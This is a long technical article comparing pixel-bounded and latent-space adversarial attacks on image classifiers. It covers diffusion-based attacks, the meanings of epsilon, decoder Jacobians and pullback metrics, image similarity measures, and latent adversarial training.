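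The column matters more than the row when comparing an attack with PGD. If a latent attack enforces a hard limit of 8/255 on the decoded image, it searches the same set of images as PGD at 8/255, and their success rates are directly comparable on the same test. Such an attack isn't unrestricted by Fazlija and colleagues' definition. Song and colleagues mention a similar case, AdvGAN, which generates its examples with a GAN but keeps the perturbations within a small norm bound. ACA searches a different set of images than PGD does, whatever its latent bound.

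Some attacks have no firm limit in either pixel or latent space, so they appear in the table but fit neither column. The size of the perturbation depends on when the attack stops and how heavily it penalises change.

### How the attacks change an image

The simplest colour attack, by Hosseini and Poovendran, represents each pixel by its hue, saturation and brightness, then shifts the hue and saturation at random. Hue is an angle on the colour wheel. A shift of 120° turns pure red (1, 0, 0) into pure green (0, 1, 0), a change of 1 in ℓ∞. The same shift turns pale pink (1, 0.8, 0.8) into pale green (0.8, 1, 0.8), a change of 0.2, and leaves grey unchanged. The hue shift can be measured in degrees, but the size of the resulting pixel change depends on how colourful the picture is. Because the attack has only two numbers to adjust, it is hard to make it produce a chosen label. When Bhattad and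 colleagues tried this on ImageNet, it succeeded 1.2% of the time.

Bhattad and colleagues' own recolouring attack has far more to adjust, and uses a neural network to keep the colours plausible. The network learned to colour black-and-white photographs using hints, which are small patches of the true colour. The attack keeps the photograph's lightness and adjusts the hints and their positions until the classifier gives the target label. It starts with 50 hints from areas where the network's colour predictions are most certain, such as a grey road, so that most of the change falls on things like umbrellas that could be any colour.

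Bhattad and colleagues divide the image's colours into eight clusters to decide where to place the hints. Taking hints from more clusters keeps the colours closer to the original but weakens the attack. With one cluster, 52.3% of the attacked images still fooled the classifier after JPEG compression, compared with 38.2% with all eight. The blue road came from a looser version of the attack that used no hints and altered the colouring network itself. Bhattad and colleagues considered that version's colours unrealistic.

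Their texture attack picks the image of the target class whose features are closest to those of the original image. It then adjusts the original's pixels until the correlations between its features resemble those of the picked image. Like PGD, it searches pixel space, but it puts no bound on how much the pixels change. A texture weight and a small number of optimiser steps, usually 14, keep the photograph from looking like a painting. Raising the weight from 250 to 500 increased white-box success on one network from 98.0% to 99.3%, but larger weights also make the change easier to see.

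Most of the newer attacks use diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. To edit an existing photograph, the attacker runs these steps backwards to get a noisy version (inversion), changes that version, then removes the noise again.

DiffAttack, introduced in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), inverts only 5 of 20 steps, which preserves the photograph's layout. It then adjusts the noisy latent code for 30 iterations with no norm bound. A penalty keeps the generator's self-attention maps, which capture the image's structure, close to those of the unattacked photograph. Inverting more steps gives the attack more freedom to change the image but distorts it. FID measures this distortion as a distance between the feature statistics of two sets of images, where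 lower means closer to real photographs. The FID was 97.9 with 10 inverted steps and 66.7 with 5, compared with 57.8 for the clean images.

ACA inverts the image to its starting noise, takes sign-of-gradient steps as PGD does, and projects the total change back inside an ℓ∞ bound κ. The 2026 survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* describes ACA as PGD on the latents of Stable Diffusion. Computing the gradient through every denoising step would take too much memory, so ACA replaces that part of the calculation with a constant of about 14.58. It also penalises squared distance from the clean image. The formula from Chen, Li and colleagues requires that the result "is natural", but no step of their algorithm measures this.

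SCA, the attack of Pan and colleagues, uses the same kind of step with κ = 0.1. Each coordinate of the starting noise has a standard deviation of about 1, so the attack can move it by up to a tenth of a standard deviation. Pan and colleagues argue that even small latent changes can alter the picture a lot, partly because ordinary inversion is only approximate. They use a more exact inversion and a detailed caption of the photograph to preserve its content. They also dropped the squared-distance penalty because they found it did little to preserve meaning.

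In *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, Zhang, Zhang and Wischik replace distance with probability. Penalising an attack by c‖x' − x‖₂² amounts to giving each image x' a probability proportional to exp(−c‖x' − x‖₂²), a bell curve centred on the original image x. Their attack, AdvPP, replaces the bell curve with a generative model fitted to the original image. For a handwritten digit, they train the model on shifted, rotated and distorted copies, so a slanted version of the digit is highly probable even when it is far from the original in pixel distance, while scattered noise is not. For a photograph, they fine-tune a diffusion model on that photograph. AdvPP then searches for images that are probable under the fitted model and that the classifier mislabels, with a weight to balance the two.

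AdvDiffuser, an attack by Chen, Gao and colleagues, runs PGD inside the denoising process. At each step it perturbs the model's current estimate of the finished image within an ℓ2 bound, which shrinks as the noise level falls. Later steps remove part of the perturbation and reshape the rest, so the sum of these bounds doesn't bound the change in the finished image. A mask limits changes to the parts of the picture that the classifier relies on most for the true label, so more of the change falls on the background.

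Few of these limits are distances, and none is a pixel distance for the finished image.

| Attack | Main limit | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | Range of the shifts | Degrees of hue, fraction of saturation |
| Learned recolouring | Number of hints and clusters | A count, not a distance |
| Texture transfer | Texture weight and number of steps | None for distance |
| DiffAttack | Inversion depth, iterations, self-attention penalty | None for distance |
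| ACA and SCA | ℓ∞ bound κ on the starting noise | Latent units |
| AdvPP | Fitted model and weight on the classifier | None for distance |
| AdvDiffuser | ℓ2 bound at each denoising step | Pixel units for the step only |

### The many meanings of ε

Papers on these attacks often keep the letter ε but change what it stands for.

| Where it appears | What ε means | Values |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | Largest change to any pixel value | 8/255 is common |
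| Song and colleagues, latent search | How far each latent coordinate can move before a penalty starts | "Small" |
| Song and colleagues, added noise | Largest noise added to the generated image | 0.3 or 0.03 |
| Chen, Chen and colleagues | The perturbation itself, with c as its bound | None |
| Pan and colleagues | Limit on a "semantic distance" | None given with the latent bound |
| Hu and colleagues | ℓ2 gap between normal and attacked denoising | 1.5 to 4 |

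Hu and colleagues call their ε the "strength of semantic constraint", although a larger value loosens the constraint. In one test, raising it from 2 to 4 increased the average success rate from 52.3% to 75.9%. An ε of 4 can't be meaningfully compared with a PGD ε of 8/255, because Hu and colleagues measure the gap between two whole partly denoised images, while PGD's ε limits the change to each pixel value. They also use ε, with the subscript θ, for the network that estimates noise, as is standard in work on diffusion models.

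### Do attackers need small changes?

The best argument for unrestricted attacks is that real attackers have no reason to stay within an ε-ball. Song and colleagues give the example of an attacker who could put stickers on a stop sign, or replace it with a new one made to fool a classifier. The new sign can have a different font and size, as long as people still recognise it as a stop sign. Chen, Li and colleagues add that defences built for norm-bounded attacks look stronger than they are, because they can fail against unfamiliar changes.

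Song and colleagues tested this on MNIST with two certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee. For the stronger one, no perturbation of up to 0.1 per pixel could fool the classifier on more than 5.8% of images. Song and colleagues generated digits that did fool it, and people gave the intended label to 88.8% of them. They point out that the guarantee still holds because it never covered such images. The 5.8% is a share of a fixed set of images, while the 88.8% is a share of images that had already fooled the classifier, so the second figure measures how often those images kept their intended label.

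They then attacked adversarially trained classifiers and listed PGD results alongside their own. Upadhyay and Mukherjee probably took the PGD baselines for their latent attack from that list, since all three percentages match, but two are swapped. Song and colleagues give 59.9% for house numbers and 20.5% for faces, while Upadhyay and Mukherjee give the reverse. Song and colleagues' order looks right, because Chen, Gao and colleagues report that the same face classifier kept 76.5% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, a failure rate of 23.5%. With that order, Upadhyay and Mukherjee's attack beats PGD on faces too, by about 46% to 20.5%, and its lead on house numbers shrinks to about 80% against 59.9%.

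Supporters also argue that semantic changes transfer better between models, but the evidence from DiffAttack is mixed. Chen, Chen and colleagues built examples on six surrogate networks and compared DiffAttack with five pixel-bounded attacks, each at its recommended settings. DiffAttack transferred best to the other networks from four of the surrogates, but a pixel-bounded attack transferred better from the remaining two. In the white-box setting, DiffAttack fell short of 100% success, while the pixel-bounded attacks reached it or came very close.

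The main objection is that without a bound, an attack may succeed by changing the true label. Song and colleagues found this by asking five people to label every image. Among the generated images meant to show a 1 that fooled the two certified classifiers, people saw a 1 in only 48.3% for one classifier and 57.3% for the other. If Song and colleagues had assumed that each image showed the intended digit, all of these images would have counted as successes.

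Other attacks face the same risk. Chen, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that uncontrolled changes can destroy most of an image's meaning, so DiffAttack penalises changes in structure. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) treats visual consistency and attack success as conflicting goals, so a ranking based only on success rewards attacks that sacrifice consistency. To support the label, Hu and colleagues use the matching image generated without the attack, and they count a success only if the classifier labels that image correctly. This shows that the generator produced the right object before the attack, but the attack may have changed it. Even if the label still fits, the change may be obvious. Fazlija and colleagues tested six unrestricted attacks with human participants and found that none was imperceptible.

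A small pixel bound gives a reason to expect that labels survive, without asking people about every image. A large enough ε can still change the label, for example by erasing a digit. A small bound also defines a set of images precisely enough for a defender to prove something about all of them, but nobody can write down the set of all images that people would call a stop sign.

The stop-sign argument is still right about what attackers can do, and a single image that fools the model and keeps its original label shows a weakness outside the ε-ball. But ranking attacks by success rate requires checking labels across the whole test. Suppose an unrestricted attack fools a classifier on 90 of 100 images, but people would keep the original label on only 60 of those. The attack has 60 real successes, fewer than a PGD attack that fools the classifier on 70 images and preserves all their labels.

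## Why a latent distance has no fixed value in pixels

Pan and colleagues' attack can move each coordinate of the starting noise by up to 0.1, and PGD at its usual setting can move each pixel value by up to 8/255. No fixed factor converts one bound into the other, because a decoder stretches some latent directions far more than others and the scale of the latent codes is arbitrary. Typical latent distances also grow with the number of dimensions, and decoding usually changes the image even when the latent distance is zero.

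### The exchange rate depends on direction and starting point

For a small step Δz from a latent code z, the decoded image changes by approximately

D(z + Δz) − D(z) ≈ J(z) Δz.

Here J(z) is the decoder's Jacobian, a table with one row per pixel value and one column per latent coordinate. Each entry is the rate at which that pixel value changes as that coordinate increases. Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017) start from this approximation in *Latent Space Oddity*. They point out that latent distances have no physical units, and that the natural distance between two nearby codes varies across the latent space because J(z) does.

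The singular values of J give the pixel distance per unit of latent distance along a set of perpendicular latent directions. Suppose a linear decoder has two latent coordinates and singular values of 10 and 0.1. A latent step of 1 along the first direction changes the image by 10 in ℓ2, and the same step along the second changes it by 0.1. A step of 1 midway between them changes it by √((10² + 0.1²)/2), or about 7.1. To guarantee a pixel change of at most 1, the latent bound would have to be 0.1, and the attack could then change the image by only 0.01 along the second direction.

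A neural network decoder's Jacobian, unlike a linear decoder's, varies across latent space. Suppose a decoder computes a pixel's value from a latent coordinate z as 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which keeps the value between 0 and 1. Increasing z by 0.1 raises the pixel by 0.025 if z starts at 0, about fifteen times as much as the 0.0017 increase if z starts at 4, where the pixel is already almost white.

Exchange rates in real generators vary much more than in these examples. *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications* (Wang and Ponce, 2021) measured them in several pretrained GANs, mostly using LPIPS to score how much the image changed. The squared singular values spanned 5 to 10 orders of magnitude, so the largest exchange rate was roughly 300 to 100,000 times the smallest. In one StyleGAN2 face generator, 7 of the 512 latent directions accounted for 99% of the sum of the squared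 singular values.

Wang and Ponce showed 185 participants images from four GANs, altered along different latent directions. Participants reported a change 93.5% of the time for the ten directions with the highest exchange rates and 48.5% of the time for the ten with the lowest, even though the steps along the high-rate directions were 5 to 10 times shorter.

Testing random latent directions would hide most of this variation. A random direction mixes all the singular directions, so its squared exchange rate is a weighted average of the squared singular values. In 512 dimensions, the variance of that average is 257 times smaller than the variance among the squared singular values. A gradient attack instead follows Jᵀ∇ₓL, which multiplies the loss gradient along each singular direction by that direction's exchange rate. Other things being equal, the attack therefore favours the directions that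 change the image most, and the average pixel change from random latent noise of size 1 would be a poor guide to what an attack of size 1 does.

The starting point matters less than the direction, at least in these GANs. Wang and Ponce compared the exchange rates at many pairs of starting points. On a logarithmic scale, the average correlation was between 0.92 and 0.99 for five image GANs, and between 0.62 and 0.73 for the StyleGAN models in their original latent space. They therefore average the rates over many starting points to get one set for the whole latent space. These averages could be used to convert latent steps into image changes, but only roughly, because the average correlations on a linear scale were only 0.38 to 0.86. The conversion also might not work for the latent diffusion models used in many recent attacks. *Geometric Decoupling* (2026) describes the behaviour of such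 measures in these models as an open question, especially for inputs unlike the training data.

### Latent units are arbitrary

Suppose someone divides every latent code by 100 and makes the decoder first multiply its input by 100. The new model produces the same images, but its latent distances are a hundred times smaller and its exchange rates from latent to pixel distance are a hundred times larger. A perturbation of size 1 in the old model has size 0.01 in the new one but produces the same attacked image.

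Rescaling only some latent coordinates can change which of two attacks looks smaller. If attack A moves the code by (1, 0) and attack B moves it by (0, 2), A has the smaller perturbation. If we then multiply the first coordinate of every code by 5 and have the decoder divide it by 5 before decoding, A's perturbation has a norm of 5 and B's still has a norm of 2, although neither attacked image has changed.

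Retraining a model can unintentionally have a similar effect. In *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of model from scratch several times on data about gene activity in cells. Similar clusters of cells appeared each time, but the latent distances between them changed significantly. Syrota and colleagues also show that the data can't determine straight-line latent distances unless the decoder is forced to have zero curvature, which rules out most useful decoders. A latent ε therefore has to be specified together with a particular trained decoder, just as a pixel ε has to be specified together with a pixel scale.

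### Dimension and the prior

Most generative models have a prior, the distribution from which they draw latent codes to make new images. It is usually a standard Gaussian, in which the coordinates are independent and each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Requiring codes to follow this prior fixes their overall scale, because codes divided by 100 would no longer follow it. But the size of a typical code still depends on the number of dimensions.

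The squared norm of a code is the sum of its squared coordinates, which average 1 each. In d dimensions, a typical code therefore has a norm of about √d, and two random codes are about √(2d) apart.

| Latent dimensions | Typical norm | Typical distance between two codes | Step of 1 as a share of that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 50% |
| 64 | 8 | 11.3 | 8.8% |
| 512 | 22.6 | 32 | 3.1% |
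| 16,384 | 128 | 181 | 0.6% |

In two dimensions, a latent step of 1 is half the distance between random codes, but in 512 dimensions it is a small adjustment. A bound on each coordinate doesn't have this problem. If Pan and colleagues' attack moves every coordinate by the maximum of 0.1, the perturbation's ℓ2 norm is 10% of a typical code's norm in any number of dimensions.

Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, corrected for dimension by dividing the latent ℓ2 norm by √d, so that a typical latent code has size 1. They ran PGD in latent space to find the smallest perturbation that changed a classifier's answer. For classifiers with ordinary training, its average size was 0.33 on MNIST digits (64 latent dimensions) and 0.097 on CelebA faces (511 dimensions). The digits therefore needed a change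 more than three times as large relative to their codes, although the norms before division were similar, at about 2.6 and 2.2.

This scaling also has a probabilistic meaning. Buzhinsky and colleagues think of a latent perturbation as noise added to the code:

z' = (z + ε · n) / √(1 + ε²), where n comes from the standard Gaussian.

Dividing by √(1 + ε²) ensures that z' still follows the prior. Here ε is the strength of the noise, and ρ is the bound on the attack. Smaller perturbations are more probable under this noise, so bounding their scaled norm also bounds how improbable they can be.

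With ε = 1, the formula shrinks the original code by 29% before the attack adds anything, and Buzhinsky and colleagues measure the perturbation from the shrunken code. Their face codes all have a scaled norm of 1, so the shrinking alone moves them by 0.29. The attack then moves them by an average of 0.09 for the same ordinary face classifier. Images decoded from the shrunken codes still looked close to the originals, but comparing the 0.09 with another attack's distance from the original code would leave out the shrinking, which is most of the movement.

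A latent code that is probable under the prior can still produce a poor image. With ε = 0.5, about half of the smallest perturbations on faces produced visible artefacts, even though the attacked codes were more probable than the original ones.

Scaling a latent distance by the prior doesn't give it a fixed value in pixels either. Buzhinsky and colleagues trained classifiers on images with and without added noise, since training with noise makes a classifier more resistant to pixel attacks. They then ran separate pixel and latent attacks on both kinds of classifier. The table gives the average size of the smallest successful perturbation, measured as its ℓ2 norm divided by the square root of the number of coordinates. The latent results are for ε = 0.5.

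| Images | Classifier training | Pixel perturbation | Latent perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 0.0041 | 0.097 |
| Faces | With noise | 0.0143 | 0.096 |
| Bedrooms and churches | Ordinary | 0.0031 | 0.106 |
| Bedrooms and churches | With noise | 0.0167 | 0.098 |

The face classifier trained with noise is about three and a half times as robust as the ordinary one when robustness is measured in pixels, but the two are almost equal when it is measured in latent distance. Buzhinsky and colleagues compared the latent attacks' images in pixel space and found larger changes for the noise-trained classifiers, even though the latent perturbations were no larger. The attacks on those classifiers presumably moved in latent directions that change the pixels more per unit of latent distance.

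Even with a fixed prior, the same images can have many different latent spaces. For example, if the prior is a standard two-dimensional Gaussian, we can rotate each code around the origin by an angle that depends on its norm, with no rotation at norm 1 and a half turn at norm 2. The rotated codes follow the same Gaussian, and a decoder that undoes the rotation produces the same images. But the codes (1, 0) and (2, 0), which were 1 apart, become (1, 0) and (−2, 0), which are 3 apart.

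### Measuring length through the decoder

Another way to measure a latent move is to follow the images it produces. Divide the path between two codes into short steps, decode the code at each step, and add up the pixel distances between neighbouring images. As the steps get shorter, the total approaches

Length = ∫ ‖J(γ(t)) γ'(t)‖₂ dt,

where γ(t) is the path through latent space and γ'(t) is its velocity. The matrix JᵀJ, which gives the length of each small step, is called the pullback metric because it carries pixel distance back into the latent space. The shortest path between two codes under this metric is a geodesic, and its length is the geodesic distance.

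In the linear example, this method correctly assigns a latent step of 1 a length of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in the other. Dividing every code by 100 makes no difference, because the Jacobian becomes 100 times larger. Syrota and colleagues prove that the same holds for more complicated changes, including rotations like the one above. If two models generate the same distribution of data, they give the same geodesic distance between the same two images. The proof assumes that different codes always produce different images, which VAEs don't guarantee. It also requires a chosen distance between images.

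Arvanitidis and colleagues tested whether these distances are more useful than straight-line latent distances. They trained VAEs on sets of three MNIST digits and used each distance to cluster the codes. For the digits 0, 1 and 2, the clustering score rose from 77.6% with straight-line distance to 94.3% with path length. It rose from 77.8% to 89.5% for 3, 4 and 7, and from 64.9% to 81.1% for 5, 6 and 9.

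A path that is longer in latent space can even be shorter in data space. Shao, Kumar and Fletcher (2017), in *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models*, trained a VAE on points from a saddle-shaped surface and compared the geodesic with the straight line between the same latent codes. The geodesic was longer in latent space but about 35% shorter on the decoded surface.

The two routes were much closer in VAEs trained on real images of faces and house numbers. Shao and colleagues found that straight latent lines in these models were nearly geodesics and that the decoded surfaces had almost no curvature. Ordinary latent distance can still be a poor measure of pixel change, because low curvature doesn't give every direction the same exchange rate. The linear decoder above has no curvature, and its straight lines are geodesics, yet its two exchange rates differ by a factor of 100. Shao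 and colleagues also tested only one kind of model, with 32 latent dimensions, and they call for tests on others.

In an ℓ2-bounded PGD attack, ε limits only the straight-line pixel distance between the original and final images, however indirect the route between them. Suppose the images along a latent path trace half a circle of radius 1 in pixel space. The path is 3.14 long, but the first and last images are only 2 apart. Comparing the latent attack's path length with PGD's straight-line distance would therefore exaggerate the latent attack's size. The straight-line distance is also easier to compute, because it requires neither a path nor a Jacobian.

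The metric is also less reliable far from the training data. Arvanitidis and colleagues note that neural networks extrapolate poorly, so a decoder's output there may mean little. They redesign the VAE so that its uncertainty grows away from the data and include that uncertainty in the metric, which makes paths through such regions longer. Attacks sometimes reach these regions. On MNIST, Buzhinsky and colleagues found that the smallest successful perturbations were large enough to move codes into regions where the generator had not been trained.

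### Changing the distance between images

A pullback metric has the same weaknesses as the image distance it is derived from. *On Linear Interpolation in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models* (2021) calls it an open question whether measuring these lengths in pixel space is meaningful, and considers using another network's features instead.

Wang and Ponce replaced LPIPS with squared pixel error and with SSIM, a formula that compares local image structure, and recomputed the metric for three image GANs. The entries of the new matrices correlated with the originals at 0.94 to 0.99 on average, so the measures largely agreed on which latent directions matter. But the overall scale changed with each measure. A length based on LPIPS is in LPIPS units and, like the latent distance it replaced, has no fixed value in pixels.

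Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, chose their image distance for a different task. A counterfactual explanation alters an image until a classifier changes its answer, in order to show people what the classifier relies on. The alteration has to be meaningful to people, so an ordinary adversarial example would be a failure. Zaher and colleagues argue that pixel ℓ2 corresponds poorly to human perception, and that the features of an ordinary classifier are vulnerable to adversarial changes themselves. They therefore use a classifier trained to resist such changes:

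G(x) = Σₖ (1/Nₖ) Jₖ(x)ᵀ Jₖ(x).

Jₖ is the Jacobian of layer k's features with respect to the image, and Nₖ is the number of features in that layer. Dividing by Nₖ stops the largest layers from dominating. Combining G with the decoder's Jacobian, J, gives the latent metric JᵀGJ, which measures a latent step as long if it changes the robust network's features a lot.

This changes which method appears to alter images least. Zaher and colleagues compared five methods on photographs of animals. They computed the robust distance with a different network from the one they used to generate the images, to reduce the risk of favouring their own method.

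| Method | What guides the latent search | Pixel ℓ2 | Robust-feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | Penalty on pixel distance | 0.73 | 2.70 |
| Zaher and colleagues | Robust-feature path length | 1.14 | 0.31 |
| RSGD | Pullback of pixel distance | 1.32 | 1.85 |
| RSGD-C | Pullback of ordinary classifier features | 1.45 | 1.75 |
| Plain gradient descent | No distance | 1.49 | 2.90 |

REVISE makes the smallest changes in pixels and the second-largest in robust features. Each of the top two methods does best on the distance it was designed to reduce, so the table can't show which distance is right. Zaher and colleagues support their distance with example images and automatic scores, but collected no new ratings from people.

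The robust distances in the table are also approximations. Zaher and colleagues compute G only at the original image, then apply it to the whole change. This is accurate for small changes, but some of these edits are large enough to turn a cat into a dog. Even an exact calculation would depend on the robust network, the layers and their weights, so distances from two papers that used different ones could not be compared without a common measure.

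### Reconstruction error at zero latent distance

Everything so far concerns the change between two decoded images. A pixel attack starts from the original photograph, while a latent attack usually starts from a decoded copy of it. If the latent attack adds δ to the code z = E(x), the total change to the image is

D(z + δ) − x = [D(z) − x] + [D(z + δ) − D(z)].

The first bracket is the reconstruction error, and the second is the change made by the attack. With no attack, δ and the second bracket are both 0, but the first bracket remains. The latent distance measures only δ, so it leaves out the reconstruction error.

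The size of the total change depends on the directions of the two parts as well as their sizes. If the reconstruction error has an ℓ2 norm of 5 and the attack's own change has a norm of 1, the total can be anywhere from 4 to 6. If the two changes are perpendicular, the total is about 5.1, and halving the attack's own change reduces it only to about 5.02. Two attacks of very different strength could therefore look almost the same size. An attack can also bring the image closer to the original by undoing part of the reconstruction error.

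The effect of reconstruction error on a classifier depends on the model and the images. Buzhinsky and colleagues' ordinary face classifier was right on 97.5% of original photographs and 98.4% of reconstructions, but in Shaar and colleagues' Stable Diffusion test, reconstruction alone sometimes caused classification errors. Each comparison therefore needs its own test with no attack.

Measuring from the reconstruction instead of the original photograph isolates what the attack added, but it leaves out the reconstruction error, which can be visible when the result is compared with the original. Normalizing flows have no reconstruction error, but their Jacobians still stretch latent steps by amounts that depend on direction and starting point, so latent distance has no fixed value in pixels there either.

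### From pixels to latent distance

The same mismatch occurs when mapping pixels to latents, because encoders have Jacobians too. If an encoder reverses the linear decoder above, a pixel change of 1 moves the latent code by 0.1 in one direction and by 10 in the other. An attacker can therefore search within a small pixel bound for the change that moves the code furthest.

Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, did this to hide AI-generated images from detectors. The detectors pass an image through the autoencoder of an image generator and measure how well it comes back. Images from that generator usually come back more accurately than real photographs, so a small reconstruction error suggests that the image is generated. The attack searches for pixel noise η that maximises

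‖E(x) − E(x + η)‖₂, subject to ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε.

Demchenko and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD at bounds from 1/255 to 10/255, using 300 generated and 100 real images. They scored the detectors by AUROC, which is 1 for perfect separation of real and generated images and 0.5 for guessing. AUROC generally fell to 0.5 or below by a bound of 3/255 or 4/255, at most half the usual PGD bound.

A second attack with the same pixel bounds directly maximises the LPIPS distance between the attacked image and its reconstruction. It was significantly more effective at fooling the detectors, so moving the code as far as possible does not make the image as hard as possible to reconstruct. In one test at 3/255, the second attack also changed the image more, with an LPIPS distance from the original of about 0.38, compared with about 0.24 for the latent-distance attack.

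These attacks search pixel space, so their ε is an ordinary pixel bound and they can be compared with PGD as usual. Measuring them by the latent distance they cause would make a small pixel change look large.

### Choosing a bound for a hidden layer

Classifiers and language models also have latent spaces, in the activations of their hidden layers. Latent adversarial training perturbs these activations during training instead of the input. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) use it in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* to protect models against failures that developers haven't anticipated. They don't expect a real attacker to have access to the hidden layers.

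Like ordinary adversarial training, the method limits the norm of the perturbation to a bound ε, but the bound applies to activations. Pixels all have the same range, while one neuron may vary a thousand times more than another. The scale of a whole layer is also arbitrary, because doubling its activations and halving the weights applied to them leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

Casper and colleagues dealt with this in several ways:

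- In the main experiments, they trained models with a range of bounds and chose the layer by trying several. They settled on the last layer before pooling in an image classifier, layer 3 of 24 in a text classifier, and layer 4 of 32 in the language model Llama-2-7b-chat.
- To compare layers of the text classifier, they set the bound to a fixed proportion of the activation norm in each batch. At a proportion of 10%, for example, a layer with a norm of 50 would get a bound of 5, and a layer with a norm of 200 would get a bound of 20.
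- To allow for differences between neurons, they also tried scaling each neuron's perturbation by the standard deviation of its activations. They found no clear difference in the results.
- In all the attacks, they kept the perturbed activations between the smallest and largest values in the unperturbed batch, to reduce the risk of reaching irrelevant parts of the latent space.

A fixed proportion corrects for a layer's scale, much as dividing by √d corrects for dimension. The layers still aren't equivalent, because a 10% change in one may affect the output far more than a 10% change in another.

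Casper and colleagues compared latent and pixel-space adversarial training without matching a latent ε to a pixel ε. They varied the bound for each method and plotted the models' accuracy on clean images against their accuracy under attacks that neither method had used in training. On ImageNet, the models with the best combinations of the two accuracies all came from latent adversarial training, which supports the claim that it works better over the bounds they tried.

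The size of a latent perturbation is hard to interpret and hard to choose in a principled way. Hidden layers lack a decoder that turns every set of activations back into an image. A latent attack can produce activations that don't correspond to any real input, so those perturbations have no pixel distance.

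## Measuring both attacks on the finished image

Pixel and latent attacks both produce an image, so one way to compare their perturbation sizes is to decode the latent attack's result and measure each attack's image against the original with the same formula. This removes latent units from the comparison. The choice of formula still matters, because the attack that changes an image less by one common formula often changes it more by another.

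### PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and FID

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is the ℓ2 distance in another form. It starts from the root-mean-square (RMS) change, which is the ℓ2 norm divided by √d for an image with d pixel values. With the RMS in levels on the 0–255 scale,

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / RMS).

A higher PSNR means a smaller change, and halving the RMS adds about 6 decibels (dB). The RMS can't exceed the largest change to any single value, so an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 guarantees a PSNR of at least 30.1 dB, and a bound of 16/255 guarantees at least 24.0 dB.

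SSIM compares small patches at the same position in the two images:

SSIM = [(2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂)] / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)].

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the patches' mean values, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, and σ₁₂ is their covariance. The small constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by numbers near zero. The score for a whole image is the average over all patches, and identical images score 1.

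Suppose a patch has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 on the 0–1 scale. If we brighten every pixel by 0.06, SSIM stays at about 0.99. If we move each pixel up or down by 0.06 in a pattern unrelated to the image, SSIM falls to about 0.85. PSNR is 24.4 dB in both cases. SSIM is therefore higher for attacks that change brightness smoothly than for attacks that add noise, even when PSNR is the same.

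LPIPS passes both images through an image-recognition network and compares the activations in several layers. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, use this version:

LPIPS(x, x') = ‖φ(x) − φ(x')‖₂.

To compute φ(x), Laidlaw and colleagues scale the activations at each position in a layer to have an ℓ2 norm of 1. They then divide each layer's activations by the square root of its number of positions and join the layers into one list. The original LPIPS also multiplies the features by weights learned from human judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues found that distances computed with AlexNet tend to be about twice as large as those computed with ResNet-50, so an LPIPS value is hard to interpret without knowing which network was used.

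FID compares two sets of images by the mean μ and covariance Σ of their features in a network called Inception:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

With a single feature, FID reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)². The formula does not compare each attacked image with its original. If an attack shuffled the photographs in a set so that each was replaced by a different one, FID would be 0.

| Measure | What it compares | Smaller change means | Value for no change |
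|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | Two images | Higher | Infinite |
| SSIM | Two images | Higher | 1 |
| LPIPS | Two images | Lower | 0 |
| FID | Two sets of images | Lower | 0 |

Zheng objects to FID because an attack on the Inception network would corrupt the features that FID compares. The same concern applies to LPIPS if an attack fools its network. Zheng also objects that LPIPS compares the distributions of two sets, but only FID does.

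### One large pixel change

The ℓ∞ norm can be computed for any decoded image, but it works badly as a common measure for the two attacks. For example, in *Latent Magic*, Zheng shows an image from the latent attack that looks almost untouched, although its largest pixel change is 0.82. Next to it is a PGD image with a bound of 0.82, which is visibly ruined. These values must be on a 0 to 1 scale, since a change of 0.82 levels out of 255 would be invisible.

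The two images have the same ℓ∞ distance, but that distance depends only on the most-changed value in each. A 256 × 256 colour image has 196,608 values. Suppose a latent attack changes 100 of them by 0.82 and all the others by 0.02. The RMS change is then about 7 levels and the PSNR about 31 dB, which is higher than the minimum PSNR guaranteed by PGD at 8/255. An ℓ∞ bound doesn't limit how many values PGD can change. With a bound of 0.82, it can turn black to light grey, white to dark grey, and mid-grey to either black or white across the whole image. If its changes average 0.5, the PSNR is at most about 6 dB.

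A decoder can easily change a few pixels by a very large amount. If it redraws the edge between a black object and a white wall one pixel to the left, every pixel along that edge changes by nearly 1, yet the picture looks the same. That may be what happened in Zheng's image, and the autoencoder might have done it without any attack.

PGD also needs far less than 0.82. Zheng ran PGD and FGSM with an ℓ∞ bound of 10, evidently in pixel levels, and ran the latent attack with no pixel bound. The table gives the accuracy left after each attack, first on the model used to build the examples and then averaged over the other three models tested.

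| Built on | Tested on | Clean | PGD | FGSM | Latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | Same model | 83.7% | 1.1% | 39.8% | 2.0% |
| ConvNeXt | Other three | 80.7% | 53.3% | 57.8% | 39.9% |
| FocalNet | Same model | 84.7% | 1.9% | 42.2% | 3.0% |
| FocalNet | Other three | 80.4% | 56.8% | 60.8% | 41.0% |
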